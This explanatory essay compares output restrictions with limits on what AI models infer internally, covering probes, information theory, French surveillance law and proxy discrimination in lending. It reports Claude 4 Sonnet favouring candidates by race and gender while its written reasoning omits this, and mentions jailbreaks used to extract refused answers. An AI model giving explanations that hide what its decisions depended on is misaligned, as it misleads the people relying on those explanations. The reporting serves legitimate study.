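# Restricting what an AI outputs versus restricting what it internally infers

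## What a model outputs, what it represents and what it uses

An output restriction is a limit on which answers an artificial intelligence (AI) system may give. A bank can confine a lending model to two answers, approve or deny, and a developer can train a chatbot to decline when a user asks who the stranger in a photograph is. Anyone can check such a limit by reading the answers. The limit does not restrict what the system infers before it answers, which may include a person's identity or a protected attribute (a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that by law or policy must not drive a decision). People who want to prevent discrimination or protect privacy disagree about whether these inferences matter. Some would restrict only the answers, while others would restrict the data that goes in, the model's internals, or the purposes the system serves. They disagree partly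 about values, but much of the disagreement depends on how a model gets from an input to an answer.

### From a photograph to a label

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. Training uses examples to adjust the numbers in these layers, called weights. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small neural network to identify the gender of a face. Their photographs came from a public collection of more than 23,000, each labeled with age, gender and race.

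This network takes in a photograph as 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each of 50 by 50 pixels. Three layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each spot. The next two layers combine these responses into 128 numbers and then into 64. The last layer turns the 64 numbers into two scores, one for each permitted label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network outputs the label with the higher probability. It was right on 90.38% of photographs it had not been trained on, compared with 52.27% for always choosing the more common gender.

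A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input at one of its inner layers. Song and Shmatikov describe the network as an encoder E, which turns the photograph x into the representation z = E(x), here the 64 numbers, followed by a classifier C, which turns z into a label. Nobody decided what each number should stand for. Training adjusted the network to produce correct labels, and the numbers took whatever values helped it do so.

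Such a list can hold much more than a label. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) describes the representations inside face-recognition models as partially invertible, meaning that another network can rebuild an approximate face from them. Those models learn to tell individuals apart, so their representations are probably richer than a gender classifier's, but the format is the same.

Language models work similarly. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a representation, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer updates that list using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the final representation of the latest token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. Photographs can be processed in the same way. According to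 *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image input for its Claude models, Claude processes a picture as patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token.

### Three ways to restrict the output

The gender network has the simplest kind of output restriction, a fixed set of classes. Its designers imposed the limit entirely in the last layer by giving it only two scores, so the network cannot output a race or a name.

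A language model could print anything in its vocabulary, so engineers who want a short list of answers mask the rest. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the usual method. At each step, software marks the tokens that the rules forbid and sets their logits to minus infinity before softmax runs, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. For a permitted token v with logit ℓ(v), *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the new probability as

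q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)),

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens w only. Suppose that a model gives 10% to "A", 5% to "B" and 85% to everything else. After masking, "A" has two thirds and "B" one third. The ratio between them has not moved, and neither has any number in the layers that produced the logits. (In a longer answer the mask does affect later steps, because the model reads its own earlier tokens.) The technique is in everyday use: Li and colleagues have built their masking software into SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models.

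In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann used a mask of this kind to study mortgage decisions. They let Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with public weights, answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny, and gave it 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of White or of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, a gap well within chance. These approval rates did not reveal that the model represented the two groups differently. The average difference between their representations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. Even at its largest, the difference was only around 1% of the size of the representations themselves,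 and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether such a difference can affect decisions.

Refusal is the third kind of output restriction, and developers impose it by training. Anthropic's guide lists naming people in images among the things Claude refuses to do. Developers choose whether their models refuse such requests. In July 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) gave six models the same street photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to identify them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5-VL named both correctly, and Mistral Small 3.2 got one of the two wrong. We can't tell from a refusal alone whether a model could have produced the right name.

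It is less obvious where refusal acts than where a mask does. Refusal training adjusts weights throughout the network, so it could in principle remove the forbidden knowledge early in the computation. Evidence from a tool for reading representations suggests that it mostly blocks the last step instead.

### Reading a representation with a probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's representations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation at one layer. Training the probe adjusts only W and b, so the model stays unchanged.

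Song and Shmatikov used a slightly larger probe, a small neural network, to look for race in their gender classifier. They ran photographs labeled by race through the encoder and stored the 64 numbers it produced for each. They trained the probe to predict the race label from these numbers, then tested it on representations of other photographs. It was right 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always naming the most common group. Race was therefore decodable, meaning that a separate predictor could recover it from the representation better than by guessing. Gender was almost no help in guessing race in this collection, since the correlation between the two labels was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

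Linear probes are still in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, uses them as a baseline for newer designs. Beating chance is a weak test, though, and Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers should also compare a probe with predictions made from simple features of the input.

Probes can also help test whether refusal training erases information. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, collected questions that three open models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a refusal, to extract numerical answers. The test did not depend on whether those answers were true. They then gave the models the neutral phrase "This document describes", followed by the country's name, and trained linear probes on the resulting representations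 to predict the jailbroken answers. For IQ, the probes' predictions correlated with those answers at more than 0.8 across the models. Some probes trained on the base versions, before the models had learned to refuse, also worked on the versions that refuse. This is evidence that refusal training does not erase the information, at least for these questions. Results for political figures and invented names were weaker.

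### Decodable, used and disclosed

Claims that information is decodable, used or disclosed are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a representation. It is used if the model's answers depend on it, so that they would change if the information changed. It is disclosed if someone outside the system can learn it from what reaches them.

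A probe can decode information from a model even when that information could not have helped the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes still told past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on models trained on ordinary sentences. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with, and training did not remove it.

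Language models can use race or gender in hiring decisions without disclosing it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for signals of race or gender. In one realistic scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11% more often than White and male ones. The decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 CVs, and the model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. An employer reading one of these explanations would have found a plausible account of skills and experience. The researchers could show the dependence on race or gender only by comparing matched CVs.

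Information can also be decodable from a model's activations without reaching the user. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, two-option questions and told it not to reveal the correct option. The model never revealed it, but a linear probe recovered it every time from the same position in the text at which the model went on to refuse.

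A probe may detect a model's guess about the user, and that guess may be wrong. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers held conversations with chatbots in which the user never stated any demographic details. A probe on Meta's Llama model never classified the user as Asian when the conversations contained no stereotyped content, but its share of "Asian" predictions rose to 24.6% by the end of conversations that did. A false inference may be as unwelcome as a true one to someone worried about privacy or stereotyping.

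A model can also disclose information that it doesn't use. Some systems split a network between a phone and a remote server. The phone computes the representation and sends it to the server, so the photograph never leaves the device. Song and Shmatikov point out that anyone who sees the representation in transit can run a probe on it. An outsider could therefore learn a person's race even if the gender label never depended on it.

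### The data processing inequality

A theorem of information theory fixes how these stages relate. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much B reduces one's uncertainty about A. It is zero when B is no help at all. Let X be the input, Z the representation and Y the output, and suppose that the model computes Y from Z alone, which mathematicians write X → Z → Y. The data processing inequality then holds:

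I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

Nobody can learn more about the photograph from the label than from the representation, because the last layer receives only the representation. The same is true for a single fact about the photograph. If S is the person's race, then I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X). The theorem requires Z to include everything the later layers receive. In a language model, that means the representations of all the tokens at a given layer, since later layers can use any of them.

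Under this bound, an output can carry much less information than the representation it is computed from. A choice between two labels carries at most one bit, while 64 numbers stored at 32 bits each can hold up to 2,048. If a model's representation is an exact copy of the photograph and its output is always "yes", the output carries no information about the person while the representation carries all that the photograph contains, and the inequality still holds. An auditor who finds nothing about race in a model's answers therefore cannot conclude that its representations contain no information about race. If a representation does contain no information about race, no answer computed from it alone can disclose any. Even a one-bit output can compromise privacy, because that bit may be what someone wanted to protect.

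The input limits how much information a representation can contain. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the representations of BERT, an early language model, cannot provide more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself. They also concluded that the representations provide the same amount of information as the sentence, since two different sentences practically never receive identical representations.

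Probes often do better in deeper layers, even though those layers add no information about the input. The layers rearrange the information already there so that a simple predictor can read it, much as a photograph of a lion is easier to act on than the same file printed as computer code. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe for the content of the picture failed 99% of the time on the input and 31% of the time near the end of the network. Similarly, even when a face photograph already contains clues to someone's race, a network's representation of the photograph can let a far simpler predictor find them.

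### Where a rule can bite

A rule can apply to a model's input data, representations, output or use. A rule about input data governs what the model receives, for instance by removing the race field from a loan application. A rule about representations requires engineers to alter the model's internal lists of numbers until a probe for race does no better than guessing. Fixed labels, masks and refusals are restrictions on output. A rule about use governs what a system's decisions may depend on and what people may do with its answers, whatever the model has inferred.

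A rule that keeps information out of an earlier stage also protects the later ones. By the data processing inequality, information that is wholly absent from one stage cannot reappear at the next unless it enters by another route. An output restriction does not protect the stages before it. A rule about use does not require keeping the information out, but whoever enforces it needs a way to tell what a decision depended on.

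## The case for controlling only the outputs

People who would restrict only a system's outputs argue that harm occurs when an output leaves the system and someone acts on it, as when a lender turns an applicant down or a chatbot gives a stalker the name of a woman in a photograph. The numbers that a network computes and overwrites a moment later harm no one by themselves. On this view, rules should apply to what the system outputs, and engineers should decide what the model infers before that point.

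### What an outsider can check

A rule about outputs is comparatively easy to check. An auditor can submit test cases and count the results without access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring gap in Claude 4 Sonnet this way, and the Bank of England researchers used the same method to show that their mortgage model approved both groups equally often.

Counting forbidden answers also gives a regulator figures to write into a rule. If a model gives a forbidden answer with probability p, the chance that it gives none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so an auditor who sees no forbidden answer in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound holds only for inputs like those tested, and people who write jailbreaks look for inputs unlike them. If the model can output only labels from a fixed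 list, the statistics are unnecessary because no other answer is possible.

A ban on inner states would be much harder to write than a ban on outputs. Suppose a law forbade any model to represent a person's race. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier would break it, although its training never used the race labels. Race can also be decoded from the photograph itself, so the law would have to specify how decodable race may be, and by which probe. A larger probe can often recover more, so the same model could pass one inspector's test and fail another's. The inspector would also need access to the weights and a large set of faces labeled by race, data that such a law would presumably discourage people from collecting.

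### The French list of eight events

In 2023 France passed a law that relies heavily on an output restriction. Article 10 of its law on the Paris Olympics lets software analyse live pictures from public security cameras and drones, as an experiment, and alert the police and other security services to certain events. The events must suggest a risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people. A decree of 28 August 2023 lists them, and FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*, give the list in English:

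- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle entering a prohibited or sensitive area, or being in one
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people packed together
- an outbreak of fire

An alert may indicate only which of these events the software has detected. It cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual. The law also bars the software from using facial recognition, biometric identification or biometric data, and from being linked automatically to other processing of personal data. The original version of the law allowed the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for at most a month at a time.

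Opposition members of parliament challenged the law before it took effect, arguing that detecting some of the events would necessarily involve biometric data, whatever the text said, and that nothing in the law ruled out discrimination. The French government (2023) answered that the cameras were already there and that officers were already entitled to watch the footage. The software would flag events and situations, not individuals, so in the government's view it could not distinguish people by origin, sex, age, clothing or religion.

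A list of permitted alerts does not guarantee equal treatment. Software that misidentified walking sticks as weapons would send the police to old people more often than to young ones, even if no alert mentioned age. A supporter of output restrictions can accept this and still favor restricting only outputs, since an auditor could find the fault by comparing false alerts across groups, but only if someone makes that comparison.

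The Constitutional Council, which rules on whether French laws respect the constitution, upheld the article on 17 May 2023. It reasoned that the cameras would collect images as before, but that systematic and automated analysis could considerably increase the number and precision of the facts extracted from them. The right to privacy therefore required special safeguards.

The Council found enough safeguards in the law. It pointed to the narrow range of occasions the law covers, the prefect's reasoned decision (which anyone affected could challenge in court), the strict limit on what an alert may contain and the permanent control by human staff. It added the condition that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it have gone. Most of these safeguards govern outputs and use, but the Council required them because of the analysis, which happens before any alert exists.

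### Is a way of walking biometric data?

The ban on biometric data is the part of the law that restricts the software's internal processing, and it has caused the most argument. The Council defined biometric data as data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. It left the government to ensure that software could detect the chosen events without such data.

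La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, does not believe this is possible. In *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance* (2023), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, it called the official position a lie. It argued that the software constantly analyses and classifies bodies, gestures and gait, and that these are "unquestionably biometric data".

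A longer brochure by La Quadrature du Net explains how software can use characteristics of the body to single out and follow a person without facial recognition. Re-identification software builds a signature from features such as clothing, height, silhouette and skin colour. It then compares signatures from different cameras, or from the same camera at different times, to reconstruct the person's route. The group describes re-identification as illegal and does not say that the decree permits it.

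FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec make the objection on legal grounds. Neither is neutral, since one often represents La Quadrature in court and the other works for it. By their count, detecting at least six of the eight events requires software to capture and analyse people's bodies. The software must also separate each person from the background, which they say arguably amounts to unique identification. If it does, the ban on biometric data would make most of the list almost impossible to use.

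The state replies, as it did to the Council, that the software reports events, not individuals. In its impact assessment for the law, it added that people stay anonymous in public spaces as long as there is no facial recognition.

The argument about separating a person from the background is weak, because software can draw a box around somebody who has fallen without being able to identify them or recognise them an hour later. The brochure's argument is better. The Council's definition covers data that "allow" identification, and a detailed enough description of a body would allow it even if nobody tried. The alerts would not show whether a particular product computes such a description, but an engineer could test for it by filming the same people with two cameras and checking whether the software's internal representations of each person match.

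The dispute supports the output view in one respect, since defining what software may compute has proved as hard as its supporters would expect. The whole scheme is lawful on one reading of the ban and mostly unlawful on the other, whereas anyone who sees an alert can tell whether it belongs to one of the eight types. But the dispute also exposes a weakness in the output view, because the state's reply describes only the software's outputs and doesn't address the internal processing that the ban concerns.

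### The trial and its extensions

The Council had told Parliament to weigh the experiment's effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy before making it permanent. A French Senate inquiry found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the scheme or dropping it. The users, including the Paris police, two public transport operators and the city of Cannes, all praised the technology. An independent evaluation committee set up by the law concluded that the scheme's design did not infringe civil liberties. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the same committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness.

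The argument from testability assumes that an independent person can obtain the outputs, or at least run the software. A bank's regulator can usually insist on that, but a passer-by in Paris can't. The alerts from the city's surveillance software go to control rooms, and people can't challenge surveillance they haven't heard of. During the 2024 Games, the Paris police authorised one use of the software from 26 July to 11 August but published the order on 30 July, when it had already been running for days. La Quadrature complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which reminded the interior ministry of its duty to publish such orders and closed the case.

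Parliament has kept the experiment going past its original end date of 31 March 2025. The Constitutional Council struck down a first extension in April 2025 on procedural grounds, but the law on the 2030 Olympics then extended the experiment to 31 December 2027. Article 50 of the 2026 security law, known as RIPOST, extends it again to 2030. The government's amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), gave the exact date as 31 December 2030. The Council upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported.

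According to La Quadrature, the new law also allows the software to run in buildings and sites open to the public that are at particular risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these sites. An authorisation can last three months, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. In 2023 the government assured the Council that the permitted occasions excluded political gatherings by definition, but its 2026 amendment proposed to cover political events too, and gave an international summit as an example.

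Since the amendment, the software can run in more places and for longer, and restricting the content of each alert does not limit how many people the software monitors. A supporter of output restrictions could say that nothing essential has changed, because the amendment kept the original aims of preventing terrorism and serious harm to people.

### Parked cars in Nice

A CNIL opinion on software used by the city of Nice suggests that harmless outputs are not enough to make a system lawful. The software monitored the street outside schools during school hours to detect illegally parked vehicles and alert the municipal police. Such alerts seem to reveal very little about anyone's private life, but in May 2025 the CNIL told the city that existing law did not permit the system. The city asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that opinion.

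In *Nice* (30 January 2026), the Conseil d'État ruled against the city. The internal security code allows cameras in public places but does not mention algorithms. The court held that the code therefore cannot be read as permitting systematic, automatic analysis of the images, and it found no other law that permits it. The CNIL (2024) had already said that police forces and cities may deploy the uses covered by the 2023 law, and that any other use needs a new law. In June 2024 the Conseil d'État had also refused to extend the 2023 law to shops that used Veesion's software to look for suspicious behaviour.

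In the Nice ruling, the court decided who may authorise the analysis, not whether parking alerts invade privacy too much. Parliament could still pass a law permitting the analysis. Even so, the ruling is a problem for the view that only outputs matter, because a city already allowed to film a street needed further legal authority to have a computer look for parked cars in the same pictures. The law treats automated analysis as a separate step because, as the Constitutional Council reasoned in 2023, it can extract far more from the pictures than officers would.

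### Naming strangers and guessing ages

The case for controlling only outputs is stronger for chatbots that refuse to name people in photographs. To describe a picture to a blind user, a model needs to process expressions, clothing and faces, and much of that detail could also help it recognise someone. A stalker needs the name, so withholding it blocks the harm while still allowing a useful description.

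Developers can measure how well an output restriction works by counting how often the model answers. For its 2023 system card on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI asked the model to identify people in photographs, including celebrities, politicians and private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported its accuracy as 0%. That is a good result for an output restriction, though it isn't evidence that the model had stopped recognising people.

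Facial age estimation is closer to the gender classifier. A website asks a visitor for a selfie, and software returns an estimated age, or only whether the visitor seems to be over 18. European data protection law gives biometric data its strictest protection when someone processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU national regulators, applied this test to a similar case in its January 2020 guidelines on video devices. The strict rule does not cover a shop that uses cameras only to sort customers by age and sex to choose which advertisements to show them, provided that it creates no templates for identifying individuals. The rule does apply if the shop uses such templates to recognise returning customers.

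By that reasoning, software that only estimates a person's age is not identifying anyone, although it still processes personal data and must follow the ordinary rules. The regulators' test also depends on the operator's purpose and whether the system makes templates, so it is not purely about outputs. Still, it lets a company analyse a face in detail to produce a limited answer, which is most of what a supporter of output restrictions wants.

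### What the view has to assume

All of these cases depend on nobody reading the representations or using them for something else. An age-estimation company that keeps the numbers its network computed for each selfie may later be able to match them against other photographs, even though its customers still receive only ages. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can train a probe on it or train away its refusals.

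Sometimes the restriction is only a setting. La Quadrature's brochure describes Briefcam, a video analysis program that many French towns have bought, as having a checkbox that turns on facial recognition. According to the brochure, field reports suggest that the box is ticked by default and that sales staff explain how to untick it if the CNIL inspects. If this accusation from a campaigning group is accurate, an inspector who examined only that day's outputs would find nothing wrong. Checking for this sort of reuse means looking at stored data, access records and software settings, so even a policy about outputs requires inspecting more than the outputs.

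The view also assumes that the permitted answers are harmless. "Person on the ground" identifies nobody, but it can bring a police officer, who can then ask for the person's papers. The decree limits this alert to people who have fallen, but La Quadrature argues that such software affects beggars and homeless people most, and that the same algorithms detect objects in the road and people asleep in the street. An age estimate can also do harm, for instance by locking a young-looking adult out of a service. Designers can reduce such harms by choosing the permitted answers more carefully. That will not be enough if the answers carry extra information, as when a model's choice between two harmless-looking labels varies with a fact it is not allowed to report.

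## The case for withholding the protected attribute, and the problem of proxies

Unawareness is the policy of leaving the protected attribute out of a model's input data. For example, a lender that doesn't want its approvals to depend on race deletes the race column before training and never supplies it afterwards. The model then cannot use race directly, even if its outputs are unrestricted. It can still use other facts that correlate with race, and most of the argument about unawareness is over how much that matters.

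### What a blind model guarantees

Many people believe that a loan officer should not consider an applicant's race or sex, even if it would make the officer's forecasts more accurate. Suppose women repay slightly more often than men. A lender that uses this fact to set a man's interest rate charges him more because of what other men did. Withholding the attribute is the simplest way to act on this belief.

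The policy is also easier to enforce against software than against people. An officer who has met an applicant probably knows their sex and race, and it is hard to show that this knowledge played no part in the decision. Gillis (2022) criticises unawareness at length in *Input Fallacy* but grants that a company can guarantee that a column is formally excluded. A regulator can check this if the company documents its inputs.

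A blind model computes its score from the permitted inputs alone, so two applicants with the same permitted inputs get the same score whatever their race. This is true of every possible applicant, whereas an auditor who counts forbidden answers learns only about inputs like those tested. Checking that a model is blind requires a reliable list of its inputs, but no probe or access to the weights.

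### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law encourages lenders to withhold protected attributes from their models. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all credit. The credit act originally covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976. Under both laws, a lender commits disparate treatment by basing a decision directly on a protected attribute. According to Gillis, a lender can't defend itself by showing that the attribute improved its predictions. Deleting the attribute from the data is the obvious way to avoid a disparate treatment claim.

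Courts have also recognised disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules with unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school diploma and an aptitude test. The claimant must identify a specific policy that produces a gap between groups. The lender or employer must then give a business justification, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. A blind model can fail this test because the test does not depend on whether the model received the attribute.

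The federal government has recently turned against disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), then removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the credit act, effective 21 July 2026. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The CFPB argued that the act's text does not mention effects and that the test was based only on reports by congressional committees. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims, although it accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and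 others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The new rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out, so mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups asked a court on 29 October 2026 to overturn the CFPB's changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending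 Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

### An example with two districts

A proxy is a permitted piece of data that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and that 400 of the applicants from A (80%) and 100 of those from B (20%) live in District N.

The lender approves everyone in district N and nobody else. It never sees applicants' groups, yet it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. An observer who knows only the district, and guesses A for residents of N and B for everyone else, will guess correctly for 800 out of 1,000 people. Without knowing the district, the observer could do no better than 50%.

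The rule is blind in the formal sense, because a member of B who lives in N gets the same answer as a member of A who lives there. People can still disagree about whether it treats the groups equally, because some compare neighbours from different groups while others compare each group as a whole.

A lender could have picked the district on purpose. American banks did something similar when they refused to lend in mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, which courts have treated as disparate treatment. Trained models raise a different problem because they can learn the same rule without anyone intending it.

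### How training finds a stand-in

Suppose that 90% of group A and 70% of group B repay their loans, and that the district makes no difference within either group. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on past cases, measured here as the average squared gap between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not). A model with no information predicts 80% for everybody, and its error is 0.16. If it were given each person's group, it would predict 90% for group A and 70% for group B, which would reduce its error to 0.15.

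A blind model that receives the district can achieve part of this improvement. Of the 500 applicants in N, 360 from A and 70 from B will repay, or 86%. Elsewhere, 74% will repay. Predicting these two rates lowers the error to 0.1564, which is 36% of the reduction that using the group itself would have brought. Training therefore gives weight to the district. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted chance of at least 80%, it approves everyone in district N and nobody else, although its engineers only asked for accurate predictions.

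The general formula shows where the group comes in. The best prediction from permitted inputs x is

P(repay | x) = P(A | x) · P(repay | A, x) + P(B | x) · P(repay | B, x).

The terms P(A | x) and P(B | x) amount to a guess about the applicant's group. The model need not compute this guess as a separate step, but if the groups repay at different rates even when x is the same, a better guess lowers the error, so training will favour any combination of inputs that improves the guess. If x accounts for the whole difference between the groups, the two repayment terms are equal and the guess does not affect the prediction.

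In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use this distinction to define proxy discrimination. A neutral practice that harms a protected group counts only if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the group. One test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the suspected proxy still predicts the outcome. In the example, the district would stop predicting repayment once the model had each applicant's group. If people in N repaid more often because a large employer had opened there, the district would still predict repayment, and the unequal approvals would be disparate impact without proxy discrimination.

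Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even though most of the customers paying more would be Black. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simpler example from car insurance, where shopping at a men's clothing store is a proxy for gender.

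Prince and Schwarcz call unintentional proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a predictive trait and no permitted data captures more directly what makes it predictive. Better data can sometimes remove the problem. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, so an insurer that could measure careful driving would have less use for sex or its proxies. No such substitute exists for the gene that causes Huntington's disease, so a model without the genetic test result would give weight to family history or visits to a support group's website.

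Under the CFPB's new rule, as summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), a neutral criterion violates the credit act only if it works as a proxy and the lender applies it with discriminatory intent. A lender whose model learned to use the district as a proxy during training would probably lack that intent. Prince and Schwarcz would still call the discrimination intentional if the lender knew about it and kept using the model. If courts agreed, lenders would have a reason to avoid testing their models for proxies.

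### Deleting proxies one by one

The natural response is to delete the district as well. Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, explain why this may not be enough. They use the name "fairness through blindness" for the idea of simply ignoring attributes such as sex or race, and they argue that redundant encoding defeats it: other data contain the same information again. Their example is a person's online history. Deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for interest in men or women would almost certainly not hide that someone is gay, because months or years of activity also reflect it. Nobody has to notice the encoding for it to affect decisions. (As the title suggests, the paper's own proposal makes use of the attribute.)

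Many weak proxies together can identify a person's group more accurately than one strong proxy. Suppose the lender removes the district, which identifies the group 80% of the time, but keeps 25 other facts that each identify it only 60% of the time. If these facts are independent within each group, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time. With 101 such facts, the figure is about 98%. Real facts overlap, so the gain would be smaller. But a reviewer who examined the columns one at a time would find nothing as suspicious as the district and might approve them all.

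Gillis tested this on records of mortgage applications in Boston. According to her slides, *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023), she trained a model on 2,000 past customers and applied it to 2,000 new ones, using simulated default rates. She first tried to predict protected attributes from the remaining columns. She reports AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. The columns were mostly traditional loan variables, and a modern lender may have far more data. If a lender uses a language model to read free text, the model can also infer race from the name of a college.

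She then removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risk of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred simply because the model had less information, which pushed everyone's predictions closer to the average. The loan variables also predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than zip code equivalents did, so a lender that removed only the zip code would have left the stronger predictors in place.

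These results show that the information was available, but they don't show that a model used it. The remaining gap may also reflect real differences in income or debt. Gillis says that recovering a protected attribute is less of a worry when it matters only as a sign of something else, such as wealth, because a blind model will then use signs of wealth directly.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a lender leaves race and gender out. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software decided every approval and price. The platform gave them all the variables in its risk model but not the risk scores. It had estimated each borrower's race from surname and address, and gender from first name.

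They compared the lender's annual return on loans to each group. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn roughly the same return from every group, so a high return suggests that a group is paying too much for its risk. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting favourable prices for their risk. The lender's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans did not explain this, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups.

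To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained two models of their own on the platform's variables, one blind and one that also used the estimates of race and gender. Their AUCs for predicting default were almost identical, at 0.665 and 0.667. But the blind model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, while the other model was accurate for every group. Using the second model would have been illegal. It would have lowered approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women.

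This is evidence against the strongest claims about proxies. If the permitted variables had fully reconstructed race and gender, adding the two attributes would have changed nothing. Withholding them did change decisions, which helped Black borrowers and hurt women. The study covers one lender, relies on guesses about race, and does not measure how much of the blind model's accuracy came from proxies. It does show that withholding protected attributes, even when proxies partly replace them, can help one protected group and hurt another, and that overall accuracy may not reveal either effect.

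### What defenders can still say

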